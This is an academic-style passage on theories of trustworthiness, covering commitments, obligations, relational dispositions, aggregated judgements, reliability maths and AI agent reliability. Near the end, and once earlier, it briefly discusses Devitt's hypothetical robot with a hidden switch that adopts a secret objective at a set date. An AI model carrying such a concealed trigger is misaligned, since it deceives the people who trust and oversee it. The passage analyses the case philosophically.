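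For Hawley, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. The fearful babysitter has met every commitment so far and, whatever her motive, is trustworthy as long as she can be expected to keep meeting them.

People can avoid unfulfilled commitments by doing what they agreed to do, and by not agreeing to do what they can't. A translator who can finish two documents a week but promises three will break a promise every week, however honest and hard-working she is. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley describes a "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines or does slapdash work, and another who overestimates his own skills. Hawley thinks many of us are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than through deliberate dishonesty. Trustworthiness therefore requires good judgement about what to take on, as well as effort.

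Simion and Kelp argue that an agent that refuses all commitments is less trustworthy than one that takes them on and sometimes fails. This is an objection to equating trustworthiness with avoiding unfulfilled commitments, since the easiest way to avoid them is to make no commitments. For example, a babysitter who answered every request with "I'll try to come" would never break a commitment.

Hawley agrees that excessive caution is a vice, but she treats it as the opposite of over-commitment, not as a form of untrustworthiness. She also argues that some roles and relationships commit people to taking on further commitments. If so, a friend who never agrees to help has already failed to meet a commitment. This argument does not apply to a recluse with no such relationships, so Hawley would have to call him trustworthy. That sounds odd, but it may mean only that nobody has grounds for complaint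 against him.

Anyone who thinks the fearful babysitter is untrustworthy will have a further objection to Hawley's view. Kelsall defends Hawley against objections of this kind by appealing to roles. Charlie's commitment to John was to keep the secret as a friend would, so he did not fully meet it by keeping the secret for selfish reasons. But Kelsall accepts that Renfield is, in one sense, more trustworthy than Van Helsing. A defender of Hawley who agrees should find it easy to accept that the babysitter is trustworthy too.

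### Obligations

Simion and Kelp define an agent as *maximally trustworthy* to do something if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil its obligations to do that thing. The obligation triggers the disposition, and the disposition's strength is the probability that the agent will fulfil the obligation in suitable conditions. An agent is more trustworthy the closer it comes to maximal trustworthiness.

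Simion and Willard-Kyle use washing up to illustrate that trustworthiness comes in degrees. George usually washes the dishes when it is his turn, but he may not if the Eurovision final is on or he has nearly finished a book. Ann may also fail during Eurovision, but never because of a book, so she is the more trustworthy dishwasher. Hardly anyone is maximally trustworthy, so calling someone trustworthy means that they come close enough to the maximum for the context. The threshold is higher for professional dishwashers than for teenagers at home.

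People also call someone trustworthy, or a trustworthy babysitter, without specifying a task. Simion and Kelp say that the threshold then has two dimensions, *breadth* (which tasks matter) and *depth* (how strong the disposition must be for each task). For a babysitter, context first determines which tasks matter, such as watching and feeding the children, and then how strong the disposition to do each must be. The choice of tasks depends partly on the speaker's practical interests.

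Suppose a babysitter would fulfil her obligation to arrive on time on 98% of occasions, to feed the children on 99%, and to give medicine correctly on 80%. If the required depth is 95%, the parents of healthy children can truly call her a trustworthy babysitter, but the parents of a child with diabetes cannot, because giving medicine is one of the tasks that matter to them. The threshold applies to each task rather than to their average, so her punctuality does not make up for her carelessness with medicine.

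This account has the advantage of covering obligations that nobody chose to take on, such as those of a child to an ageing parent. The obligations need not be moral. A professional thief can be highly trustworthy at fulfilling contracts for stolen goods without being trustworthy in general. Simion and Kelp also apply the account to machines, deriving their obligations from their functions.

Trustworthiness requires no special motive, so the fearful babysitter can be trustworthy if her disposition is strong enough. Its strength depends on which conditions are suitable. Simion and Willard-Kyle describe someone who looks after a dog only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does, and deny that he is trustworthy. His parents, like the camera over the cashier's till, make up for a disposition he lacks. The babysitter's fear is her own, but it keeps her punctual only while somebody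 could report her. If the suitable conditions include evenings when nobody could report her, her disposition is weaker than her perfect record suggests.

### When the instructions run out

Shemmer thinks all these accounts leave something out. In his main example, friends ask you to look after their baby for two hours. You agree, but tell them that half an hour after they are due back, you have to catch a train to London for an important meeting. They do not return on time, and you cannot reach them. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you do not know well, or take the baby to London. What would a trustworthy person do?

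Shemmer calls such situations "discretionary circumstances" and argues that no set of instructions could prevent them, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. Existing accounts give too little guidance on how to act in them. Goodwill towards your friends does not settle what to do with the baby, and neither does an instruction to fulfil your obligations, unless you already know what they now are.

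He considers several possible rules and gives a counterexample to each.

- **Do anything you like.** A friend abroad asks you to buy an expensive bouquet and deliver it to someone, who dies before you arrive. The florist has closed for good. You throw the flowers away and go to the cinema, although you could have given them to the dead man's children.
- **Complete as much of the task as you can.** Your boss asks for four pastries for four guests, and the only bakery has three left. You buy three, knowing that this will offend whoever goes without.
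- **Do what is best for the trustor.** A friend who is ill asks for a yogurt with 3% fat, but the shop has only fat-free and 5%. You choose the fat-free one because it is healthier, although you know that she dislikes it.
- **Do what morality requires.** In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone asks Al Neri to kill a rival. Suppose that the arrival of a police car prevents the murder. Morality requires Neri to tell the police about the plan, but that would not be trustworthy towards Corleone.

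Shemmer concludes that trustees should do what the trustor would have wanted them to do to achieve the trustor's aim, if the trustor had thought about the new circumstances. But a trustee can refuse without being untrustworthy if she would rationally have refused the same request at the start, had she known how her own situation would change. For example, a trustee who agreed to deliver a parcel three miles away may refuse if the address turns out to be forty miles away and she would never have agreed to drive that far.

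The Neri example also counts against Simion and Kelp's view. If all his obligations are moral, he fulfils them by telling the police. Simion and Kelp could reply that Corleone's request gave Neri a new, non-moral obligation, as a contract does for the thief. Shemmer answers that they would then have to say what obligations such a request creates once the original task has become impossible. His own rule could supply that account, and he thinks it is compatible with most accounts of trustworthiness.

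The fearful babysitter also has a practical weakness when she must use her own discretion. If the parents were late, her fear would give her a reason to do whatever was least likely to lead to a complaint. This might be what the parents would have wanted if they were going to find out what she did, but if they would never find out, her fear would give her no reason to consider their wishes. The parents therefore have reason to care about her motives even if they only want her to look after the children properly.

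### Competence and what must be added to it

The fearful babysitter differs from one who is very fond of the family and would never knowingly let them down, but who accepts every booking. Several times a year, this second babysitter finds that she has promised the same evening to two families.

| Account | Fearful babysitter | Overbooked babysitter |
|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | Trustworthy while her fear makes her likely to come | Untrustworthy if she is too unlikely to come |
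| Baier | Untrustworthy, because she lacks goodwill | Has goodwill but lacks competence |
| Hardin | Trustworthy while it is in her interest to come | Not clear, because she may have the right interests |
| Jones | Untrustworthy, because she responds only to the threat | Responds to the parents' dependence but misjudges what she can do |
| Potter | Untrustworthy, because she does not act from good character | Untrustworthy, because the parents cannot count on her |
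| Hawley | Trustworthy if she can be expected to keep her commitments | Untrustworthy, because she takes on too many |
| Simion and Kelp | Trustworthy if her disposition is strong enough | Untrustworthy if she fails too often for the context |

The accounts disagree much more about the fearful babysitter than about the overbooked one, because nearly all of them require competence. Jones and Hawley do so explicitly. In her Tanner lecture on trust, Baier said that trust includes a belief in the other person's competence and goodwill. Gambetta does not list competence separately, and neither do Simion and Kelp, but on their accounts incompetence makes an agent less trustworthy because it makes success less likely. Hardin's definition may be an exception, as it mentions only interests. But he may have taken competence for granted, since no interest would allow the overbooked babysitter to be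 in two houses at once.

This competence includes knowing one's own limits. The overbooked babysitter may be excellent with children, but she is poor at judging how many evenings she can work. Jones distinguishes basic trustworthiness, which her definition covers, from "rich" trustworthiness, which also requires people to signal correctly what others can count on them for. The babysitter gives the wrong signal when she accepts every booking.

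The accounts differ over what must be added to competence, and there may be no single answer. Clark (2024) argues that trustworthiness is "radically pluralist", because people are vulnerable to each other in different ways, and different features of an agent protect them. Clark thinks reliance matters most in dealings with businesses, and that a business has a special obligation when it offers its reliability as a reason for others to act. Parents who book through an agency may likewise want only a competent person who will turn up, and fear of a complaint may be enough to ensure that. But parents who ask a friend usually want her reason for coming to be that they are counting on her.

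## Is trustworthiness relative to other agents?

A friend who babysits because the parents are counting on her might do nothing for a neighbour who counted on her in the same way. Jones's definition allows for this because it defines trustworthiness with respect to a particular person in a particular domain. Devitt also calls trustworthiness relational, but "relational" can mean at least three things.

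Calling trustworthiness relative may mean that another agent is part of the disposition's trigger. The friend is disposed to come when these parents count on her, but not when the neighbour does, so her disposition is *directed*. Things without minds have directed dispositions too. A magnet attracts iron but not copper. *Finkish Dispositions* describes paired dispositions, in which two things are disposed to respond to each other and produce the response together. The resin and hardener in an epoxy glue are like this, because neither sets until it meets the other. A directed disposition can still be intrinsic, since a perfect duplicate of the magnet would also attract iron but not copper.

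"Relational" may instead mean extrinsic, so that an agent's trustworthiness would depend partly on its surroundings, as an astronaut's weight does.

Calling trustworthiness relative may also mean that the right description depends on the speaker's standards. Devitt's comparison with tallness suggests this meaning, since a man of 175 cm is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Simion and Kelp's threshold has a similar effect. If one sender wants couriers who are on time in 90% of cases and another wants 99%, they can disagree about whether to call a courier who is on time in 95% of cases trustworthy, while agreeing about what he would do.

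### Dispositions that depend on their surroundings

Trustworthiness cannot be an extrinsic disposition if every disposition is intrinsic. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, and one of her examples is a key. A front door's key has the power to open it. This power looks like a disposition, with turning the key as its trigger and the door's opening as its manifestation. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself has not changed.

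Lewis, Johnston and George Molnar held that dispositions are intrinsic. Park (2017) defends this view against McKitrick in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* and offers a rival definition of dispositions. Park argues that this definition is simpler, fits better with the definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" that Lewis and McKitrick use, and respects the intuition that an object would have dispositions even if nothing else existed.

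The last reason is persuasive for only some descriptions of the key. A key alone in the universe would still have the right shape to open locks of a certain pattern. It is much less obvious that it would have the power to open a particular front door, since there would be no door. If the owner changes the lock, the key keeps the general power but loses the specific one. The owner needs to know about the specific power, even if metaphysicians disagree about which of the two is the real disposition.

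Whether trustworthiness is like the key's specific power depends partly on which account of trustworthiness we accept. Suppose an executor is disposed to pay a legacy to whoever a sealed will names. The testator replaces Ann's name with Ben's and tells nobody. The executor has not changed, but Ben can now count on him for the money and Ann cannot. On Gambetta's account, the executor has become less trustworthy with respect to paying Ann, because he is no longer likely to pay her. On Simion and Kelp's account, he is as trustworthy as before, because he is still disposed to fulfil his obligations and no longer has an obligation to pay Ann. The second verdict seems better, because Ann has no complaint against the executor.

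Competence gives a stronger reason to think that trustworthiness is partly extrinsic. If a hospital changes the colour code on its medicines and forgets to tell one nurse, she would give patients the wrong medicine, even though she is as careful as ever and remembers the old code perfectly. Like the key, she has lost a specific power because something else changed. Since nearly every account of trustworthiness requires competence, she is no longer trustworthy with medicine in this hospital, at least until someone tells her the new code.

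Trustworthiness can therefore be both dispositional and relational, as Devitt says. This is true if McKitrick is right that dispositions can be extrinsic. It is also true if Lewis is right that they cannot, because an intrinsic disposition can still be directed at some agents and not others, which is all the friend's case requires.

### The car and the drone

Smart and colleagues classify views of trustworthiness by how much someone must specify to make a complete claim. On a one-place view, "the courier is trustworthy" is complete. A two-place view also requires a trustor, and a three-place view requires both a trustor and a task or domain. The question interests them because governments want national identification systems that are trustworthy to every citizen, which seems impossible if nothing can be trustworthy to people whose interests conflict.

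Smart and colleagues give the case of a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd of pedestrians. If the car does so, it seems trustworthy to the terrorist but not to the pedestrians. If it accepts the instruction but then takes him to a police station, the reverse seems true. They say this makes it look as though trustworthiness is in the "eye of the beholder" rather than a property of the car.

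However, the terrorist and the pedestrians could all know exactly how the car responds to such instructions, and agree that the pedestrians can count on it and the terrorist cannot. The car is disposed to treat them differently, but that disposition is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, a good lock admits the owner and keeps out burglars, and the burglars have no reason to deny that it is a good lock.

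The second case is a military drone that belongs to one side in a war, the blue force. Blue soldiers can count on the drone but red soldiers cannot, because helping the blue force partly consists in harming the red force. A more ordinary case is Jane, who does whatever Sarah trusts her to do but always lets Bill down. Both cases support a two-place view, on which someone or something is trustworthy relative to a particular agent.

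Other cases support the view that trustworthiness is also relative to a domain. A dentist may be trustworthy with teeth but not with secrets. Smart and colleagues quote Robbins, who would trust his wife to edit a paper but not to fly a plane. She presumably wishes him well in both, but is competent only at editing. If trustworthiness is a three-place relation between a trustee, a truster and a domain, is everyone infinitely untrustworthy, since there are infinitely many things that any person cannot do?

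Smart and colleagues treat one-place trustworthiness as intrinsic and say that two- and three-place accounts deny this. But the number of places does not settle whether trustworthiness is intrinsic. Jane may help Sarah and fail Bill entirely because of her own attitudes, in which case a perfect duplicate of her in the same position would do the same. Conversely, "the astronaut weighs 120 newtons" mentions only the astronaut, but it is true because she is on the Moon.

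### Fulfilling trust or refusing it

Smart and colleagues think an agent can be trustworthy without qualification, because trustees can influence what other people expect of them. They begin with promises and make a point like Hawley's about over-commitment. Someone who promises to repay a loan that she has no means of repaying is not a good promisor, even if she then wins the lottery and repays it.

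On their "expectation-oriented" account, a trustworthy agent is similarly disposed to minimise errors in the expectations people form when they trust it, either by meeting those expectations or by correcting them. If a red soldier tried to rely on the drone, the drone could signal that it would not help him, and he would have no reason to feel betrayed. Nobody calls a human soldier untrustworthy for refusing to defect. Jane can tell Bill not to count on her, and Robbins's wife can decline to fly the plane. Her refusal is a sign of trustworthiness, since an untrustworthy person might have agreed and put his life in danger.

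The account covers only expectations that come from placing trust. If someone expects a woman to be bad at mathematics because of a stereotype, she does not become untrustworthy by being good at it.

Smart and colleagues give no formula, but a simple sum captures the idea. Let *eᵢ* be the chance that the *i*-th trustor goes on expecting something that the trustee does not do, and let *wᵢ* be the weight that the trustee gives to that error. The trustee is disposed to minimise

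*E* = Σ *wᵢeᵢ*.

When the red soldier learns that the drone won't help him and stops relying on it, his *eᵢ* falls to zero, just as it would if the drone had helped him. Trustworthiness is relative if some people's expectations have greater weight than others', and absolute if every error has the same weight.

Strictly equal weights would have odd results. Suppose a traveller has agreed to bring insulin to one person and send postcards to two others, but has time for only one of these errands. With equal weights, she should send the postcards, because that disappoints one person instead of two. The account is more plausible if the weights depend on how much each trustor stands to lose, but not on who the trustor is. The drone could still be trustworthy without qualification, as long as it corrected a red soldier's mistaken expectations as readily as a blue soldier's.

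This does not make the relative views wrong, and Smart and colleagues do not claim that it does. Blue soldiers can count on the drone to protect them, but red soldiers can count on it only to refuse honestly, so someone who hears that the drone is trustworthy still needs to know which side it is on.

Smart and colleagues also describe a case in which their solution fails. A blue soldier is committed to serving his own side, and his orders are to win the red force's trust and then betray it. He must let down one side or the other, as Jones's spy must. The operators of a national identification system face a similar conflict if they have promised both to protect citizens' privacy and to do whatever officials ask. Smart and colleagues recommend avoiding commitments that can conflict. This is good advice for designers, but it means that unqualified trustworthiness depends on not already having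 incompatible commitments.

### People who cannot withdraw

A refusal helps the trustor most when she has an alternative. Jones points out in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that some dependencies are inescapable, and that people may have to count on something they gravely doubt will happen. A prisoner, for instance, depends on her guards for water. Suppose one guard tells her every morning not to expect any from him, and then brings none. Her expectations of him are accurate, but it would be absurd to call him trustworthy.

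The guard is untrustworthy even though he gave a warning, because his job obliges him to bring water and the warning does not cancel that obligation. A defender of the expectation-oriented account could say that he is only cruel, but that description better fits a passing driver who tells a stranded motorist that he will not help. The driver is unkind but not untrustworthy, because he has no such obligation. Hawley's account and Simion and Kelp's both explain this difference better than an account based only on expectations.

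A trustee can refuse and remain trustworthy only if she is still free to refuse. That depends on her role, what she has already agreed to do, and often whether the trustor could still turn to someone else. An anaesthetist can decline to take part in an operation a week beforehand, but not halfway through it.

The same difficulty affects the car and the drone. Pedestrians depend on a driverless car to brake whether or not they have thought about it, and a sticker reading "this car may not stop" would not make a car with bad brakes trustworthy to them. A red soldier who surrenders depends on the drone not to fire. If its operators had announced that it would ignore surrenders (the laws of war forbid even announcing this), he would know what to expect, but the drone would be no more trustworthy to him.

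Smart and colleagues suggest that national identification systems should have clear public policies, so that people know what to expect. Clear policies are better than misleading ones, but a citizen who needs the system to collect her pension cannot switch to another. If the policy openly allows any official to read her records, her expectations may be accurate while the system remains untrustworthy with her private information.

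### Signalling what others can count on

The expectation-oriented account has much in common with Jones's "rich" trustworthiness. A richly trustworthy person correctly signals what others can count on her for. If someone trusts her to do something she will not do, she tells them so and invites them to withdraw their trust.

For Jones, people signal that others can count on them by doing things that anticipate what others will need, not just by saying "trust me". A new colleague might send her part of a report before anyone asks for it. Jones adds that people signal all the time, whether they want to or not, because others draw conclusions from things like their roles. If passengers on a plane expect medical help from someone because she is called "Doctor", she may have to explain that her doctorate is in history. Friends can help people signal correctly by pointing out strengths and limits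 they have missed, and certification boards can test people's competence and tell others about it.

Rich trustworthiness is more clearly extrinsic than basic trustworthiness, because it depends on signals, which work only if the audience understands them. In Bulgaria, a nod traditionally means no. A visitor who nods there to accept a request, as she would at home, may leave her host thinking that she has refused. She would still keep her word, but she no longer signals her intentions correctly.

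Jones observes that prejudice can stop people from trusting someone who is trustworthy, which she regards as a form of disrespect. In such cases the audience is at fault, and the distrusted person may have signalled her trustworthiness as well as anyone could. It would be unfair to conclude that this person lacks a virtue, even though others have lost the chance to rely on her.

Unlike Smart and colleagues, Jones does not conclude that trustworthiness can be absolute. She considers the possibility that someone who has signalled her limits is thereby trustworthy, even in domains where others cannot rely on her, but her definition of basic trustworthiness still has three places (the trustee, the person relying on her, and the domain). A three-place definition seems better for practical purposes, because a general habit of honest signalling is useful mainly for telling people whether they can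 count on the trustee, and for what.

### Trust that makes people trustworthy

Trustors can also influence trustees. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that trusting people can help make them trustworthy. Alfano's *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* similarly describes trust as a self-fulfilling prophecy that can lead people to "become or at least simulate trustworthiness".

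Being trusted could make someone trustworthy in at least two ways. Pettit's explanation is that people want others to think well of them. Trusting someone shows a good opinion of him, and he has a reason not to lose it. Jones describes a more hopeful process, in which the trustor treats the trustee as competent and responsive, and he comes to act that way. The careless teenager who would become responsible if left in charge of the house may be an example.

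Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to give her apprentice the keys. She wants someone who will lock up properly at least 85% of the time, and his record with other duties suggests he would do so 70% of the time. If being trusted with the keys would raise that to 90%, she should give them to him. Her decision should depend on how likely he is to lock up *if she trusts him*, which may be higher than his earlier record suggests.

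Alfano's qualification "or at least simulate" is important because the apprentice might lock up only to keep the shopkeeper's good opinion, and stop once he was sure that she would never find out. On Jones's account, he would then be no more trustworthy than the babysitter who turns up out of fear, but he would be trustworthy if the shopkeeper's trust had taught him to care that she was counting on him. His record would be the same in either case as long as she checked the door each morning.

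Even when being trusted makes someone trustworthy, his trustworthiness need not be extrinsic. A furnace makes a glass fragile, but once the glass exists, its fragility depends on its own structure. The apprentice may likewise owe his sense of responsibility to the shopkeeper, but it is now part of his character. If he needs her continued encouragement to keep it, it is less stable than the glass's fragility, but it still depends on her only causally.

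### Does judgement make an agent trustworthy?

McGeer and Pettit's argument allows a charitable reading of Devitt's statement that one agent's subjective judgement "establishes" another's trustworthiness. A favourable judgement can lead someone to trust another person, and that trust can make the other person more trustworthy. However, this happens only sometimes, and only with agents that respond to trust, which a compass, for example, does not.

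On a stronger reading, judging an agent trustworthy makes it trustworthy, so nobody could ever misplace trust. Devitt's own example of a robot with a hidden switch counts against this reading, because everyone who trusted the robot was mistaken from the start.

A defender of the stronger reading might appeal to an ideal judge, who knows everything relevant and reasons well. The people who trusted the robot were not ideal judges, so this version allows them to be mistaken. But an ideal judge would need grounds for her verdict, and these would presumably be facts about the robot's program. It is then more natural to say that these facts make the robot untrustworthy, and that the judge would recognise this because she knows them.

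Jones's comparison between trust and fear supports the same conclusion, since being afraid of a harmless spider does not make it dangerous. It can be reasonable to trust someone who is not yet trustworthy, as the shopkeeper may have done with her apprentice, but the trustor is then hoping to make that person trustworthy.

Judgements can create an official status. In Devitt's probation example, the manager's decision makes the employee a permanent member of staff, perhaps with access to the safe. A security clearance likewise exists because someone with authority granted it. Such decisions permit others to rely on a person, but whether doing so is wise depends on what the person is like, since a thief can pass probation and a spy can hold a clearance.

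Trustors can also change a trustee directly. Smart and colleagues mention a person who adjusts the settings on a new smartphone until it works as she expects. She has helped make the phone trustworthy to her by changing it, not just by judging it.

### Combining judgements

If judgements detect trustworthiness, combining several of them may detect it better. Devitt gives the examples of peer assessment and wireless sensor networks in which nodes check their neighbours. In these networks, beacon nodes send out their locations so that other nodes can work out their own. The checks matter because an attacker may take over a beacon node and make it report false locations.

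A neighbour can check a beacon by comparing the distance implied by the beacon's reported position with the distance estimated from its signal. Suppose a beacon reports a position 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the neighbour, which would put them 50 metres apart. If the strength or timing of the signal suggests a distance of only 20 metres, the neighbour files a negative report. Nodes then ignore any beacon whose reputation falls too low. One faulty neighbour need not do much harm, because the others can outvote it.

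*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a way for machines such as self-driving vehicles to handle contradictions in the information they share. The system gives priority to machines with better qualities, such as better perception, whereas majority voting treats them all as equally good. In fog, for example, one vehicle with a good radar might be right about an obstacle that several vehicles with ordinary cameras have missed. The method requires a reliable way to tell which machines perceive well, and a mistake about that would affect every decision based on it.

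Combining judgements works less well if the judges have trusted the agent with different things, or if the agent treats them differently. Suppose Sarah gives Jane five stars out of five and Bill gives her one. The average of three suggests that Jane is moderately dependable, but she is always dependable for Sarah and never for Bill. A stranger would learn more from knowing how Sarah differs from Bill. A dentist's average rating is similarly misleading if it combines reviews of her fillings with complaints about her gossip.

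A more serious problem arises when the judges share an error. Suppose a faulty survey gives every neighbour in the sensor network a position 30 metres too far east. The neighbour at the origin is then recorded as being 30 metres east of it. An accurate beacon correctly reports that it is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the origin. From these two positions, the neighbour calculates a distance of 40 metres, but the signal shows that the true distance is 50. It therefore files a negative report about an accurate beacon, and neighbours elsewhere may do the same.

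A beacon with the same 30-metre error as its neighbour would pass the check. It would report a position 60 metres east and 40 metres north, and the neighbour would calculate a distance of 50 metres, which matches the signal. The check tests only whether the nodes' positions are consistent with one another, so it can't detect an error they share. Adding more neighbours from the same faulty survey would only increase the confidence assigned to the wrong positions.

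People can make the same kind of mistake. If every member of a promotion panel mistakes confidence for competence, their agreement is weak evidence that a candidate is competent. The error may be hard to correct, because a person with a bad reputation gets fewer chances to show that it is undeserved. Extra judges help most when their errors are independent, so a judge with a different source of information is more useful than another who relies on the same one. In the sensor network, a single node whose position engineers had measured separately could expose an error that hundreds of neighbouring nodes had failed to detect.

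## Over what times, places and conditions does trustworthiness hold?

A reputation sums up what an agent did at certain times and places, but a trustor usually wants to know what the agent will do later, and perhaps somewhere else. Devitt's phrase "within spatiotemporal bounds" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the agent's disposition lasts only for a time or works only in certain places, or that people have evidence of the disposition only from certain times and places, however far it extends.

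In her example of the probationary employee, the manager has about sixty working days of evidence after three months, all from one office. If the employee is honest, she was probably honest before she arrived and will stay honest if she changes jobs, so her honesty extends much further than the evidence for it. Conversely, a London taxi driver may have shown thousands of passengers over thirty years that she knows the streets, but if she moves to Leeds, she will get lost, though passengers there can still count on her to charge the right fare.

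Losing a disposition is also different from having one that was always limited. A guard dog that goes deaf has lost a disposition, but a night watchman who always falls asleep at 2 a.m. has not, because he was never disposed to watch all night. An employer who knows this can still trust him with the evening shift.

### Skill, state and surroundings

The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides a competence into three parts, which he calls seat, shape and situation. The seat is the lasting basis of the skill, the shape is the agent's present state, and the situation is the agent's surroundings. A good driver keeps her skill when she is drunk, but she is in no shape to drive. Even when sober, she can't drive well on a sheet of ice. She is fully competent only when all three parts are in order.

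| | Seat | Shape | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Skill in working wood | Sober and rested | Sound tools and timber |
| Compass | Magnetised needle | Needle free to turn | No iron nearby |
| Employee | Knowledge of the job | Awake and well | Familiar office and equipment |

The carpenter is highly skilled and experienced, but after a divorce he starts drinking and becomes unreliable. Devitt uses him to explain why her model of trust lists reliability separately from skill and experience, which he still has. In Sosa's terms, the drinking has harmed his shape but not his seat. Years of drinking could damage the seat too, for example if his hands began to shake even when he was sober.

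Someone who is temporarily unable to do a job can still be trustworthy. A surgeon who is asleep at 3 a.m. cannot operate, but a patient with an appointment at ten can trust her, because she will be awake by then. Customers of a carpenter who is often drunk cannot count on him to be sober when they need him. Suppose he is sober on 70% of working days, and does 98% of his jobs well when sober and 50% when drunk. A customer who books in advance has about an 84% chance of getting good work (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5). A neighbour who can see that he is sober this morning has a 98% chance, and so can reasonably rely on him more than the customer can.

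The compass fails because of its situation. Its needle still lines up with the magnetic field around it, but the iron nails have distorted that field and so mask the needle's disposition to point north. If someone has left a box of nails beside the compass, a sailor only has to move the box. But a ship's compass usually sits in a stand, and if the nails hold the stand together, a sailor who bought the two as one instrument may fairly say that the instrument is faulty. What counts as the situation therefore depends on whether she is relying on the needle or the whole instrument. Some limits are harder to remove, such as the one near the magnetic pole, where an ordinary compass is of little use because the field points almost straight down.

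Sosa's division concerns competence, but motives can vary in similar ways. The club treasurer who would steal a large sum is honest only in situations where the sums are small. We also cannot use the division alone to decide who is to blame. A carpenter with flu and a carpenter with a hangover are both in poor shape, but most customers would blame only the one with the hangover.

### Reliability over time

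The engineering definition of reliability already includes such limits, because it refers to stated conditions and a stated period. Quantifying reliability requires a failure rate, λ, the chance per unit of time that a working item fails.

The calculation is simplest if the rate is constant. Divide a period *t* into *n* short intervals. The chance of surviving each one is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of surviving them all is about (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

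*R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

Calling a pump reliable means little without specifying for how long. A pump with a constant failure rate of 0.001 per hour has a reliability of about 0.905 over 100 hours, but only 0.368 over 1,000 hours. Its average life is the reciprocal of the failure rate, or 1,000 hours, so only about 37% of such pumps last as long as the average.

A constant failure rate also means that the pump does not age. If it has already run for 1,000 hours, its chance of running for another 100 is still 0.905. This is a reasonable assumption for failures with outside causes, such as lightning strikes, but not for parts that wear out. Many machines fail often at first because of manufacturing faults, then less often, and then more often again as they wear. A long record of good service can therefore be a reason to expect an old machine to start failing more often.

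A group's failure rate can fall without any member becoming more reliable. Suppose a firm hires equal numbers of careful and careless recruits and dismisses anyone who makes a serious mistake. The careless recruits make such mistakes at a rate of 0.05 per day and the careful ones at 0.005, so the average rate on the first day is 0.0275. After sixty days, about 94% of the remaining recruits are careful, and the average has fallen to about 0.008. The average fell because probation removed most of the careless recruits, though the manager may believe that probation taught people to be careful.

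### Which description of the conditions?

The same agent can be reliable or unreliable depending on how we describe what it is doing. Philosophers call this the generality problem and discuss it mainly as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose a man without his glasses sees a tree at dusk and believes it is an oak. His belief came from vision, but also from vision at dusk, and from vision at dusk without glasses. These processes have different success rates, and critics of reliabilism, including Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, argue that the theory gives no principled way to choose among them.

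AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the research organisation METR, describes how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is roughly 50% reliable on "tasks of about two hours", but that average doesn't describe its reliability on most of the individual tasks.

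A description of a task and its conditions can be too broad to show differences that matter, or so narrow that there is no record to learn from. For example, nobody has a success rate for delivering one particular parcel on a particular Tuesday with a flat tyre. Engineers deal with this by specifying in advance the system's function, its operating conditions and its operational profile, which is how often it will face each kind of demand.

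Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this solution does not yet work for AI agents. Nobody can list in advance all the instructions and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software and data around it keep changing. Failure is also hard to define, because an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps.

A trustor can often choose a description by starting with what she needs and adding the features she knows make a difference. If she is sending a parcel in heavy snow, the courier's record in snow is more relevant than his overall record. If he has made only two deliveries in snow, she may also have to include deliveries in heavy rain, although they are less relevant. Her purposes affect which description she chooses, but they don't change how often the courier is late in snow.

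She should also choose before she sees the results. If a manufacturer claims that its car never crashes in the conditions it was designed for, but removes fog from its list of those conditions after a crash in fog, it can keep a perfect record however often the car crashes.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual method rules out any value of *p* that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains is the solution to

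(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, but it does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. That chance would also depend on how common good and bad agents were to begin with.

For the probationary employee, sixty clean days put an upper bound of about 5% on the daily chance of a serious mistake. This is limited evidence of reliability over a longer period. Someone who makes a serious mistake on 1% of days has a 55% chance of a clean probation, but about a 90% chance of making at least one serious mistake in the following year of 230 working days.

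A trustor needs a longer record when more is at stake. Devitt suggests that we may need to trust a brain surgeon to degree 0.99, but a checkout clerk only to degree 0.65. If we treat these as success rates, seven flawless transactions would be enough for the clerk, while the surgeon would need about 300 flawless operations. In aviation, Rabanser and colleagues report a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this from a clean record alone would take about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to use what they know about how an aircraft works.

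The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases in which people will rely on the agent. A thousand runs of a simulator that always leaves out crosswinds are not a thousand independent checks on whether an aircraft can land safely. Similarly, hundreds of successes by GPT-5 on tasks it always solves give no reason to trust it with tasks it always fails. Devitt gives the example of a system that works well for native English speakers but fails where people mix languages.

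Finally, the agent must stay the same. After a software update, an old record partly describes a different program, and some machines also change themselves by learning. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, conclude that systems whose functions change during use need monitoring while they run as well as checks beforehand.

### Grue and the hidden date

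Devitt bases her robot, which switches to a secret objective in 2025, on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". On her definition, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make conflicting predictions about unexamined emeralds.

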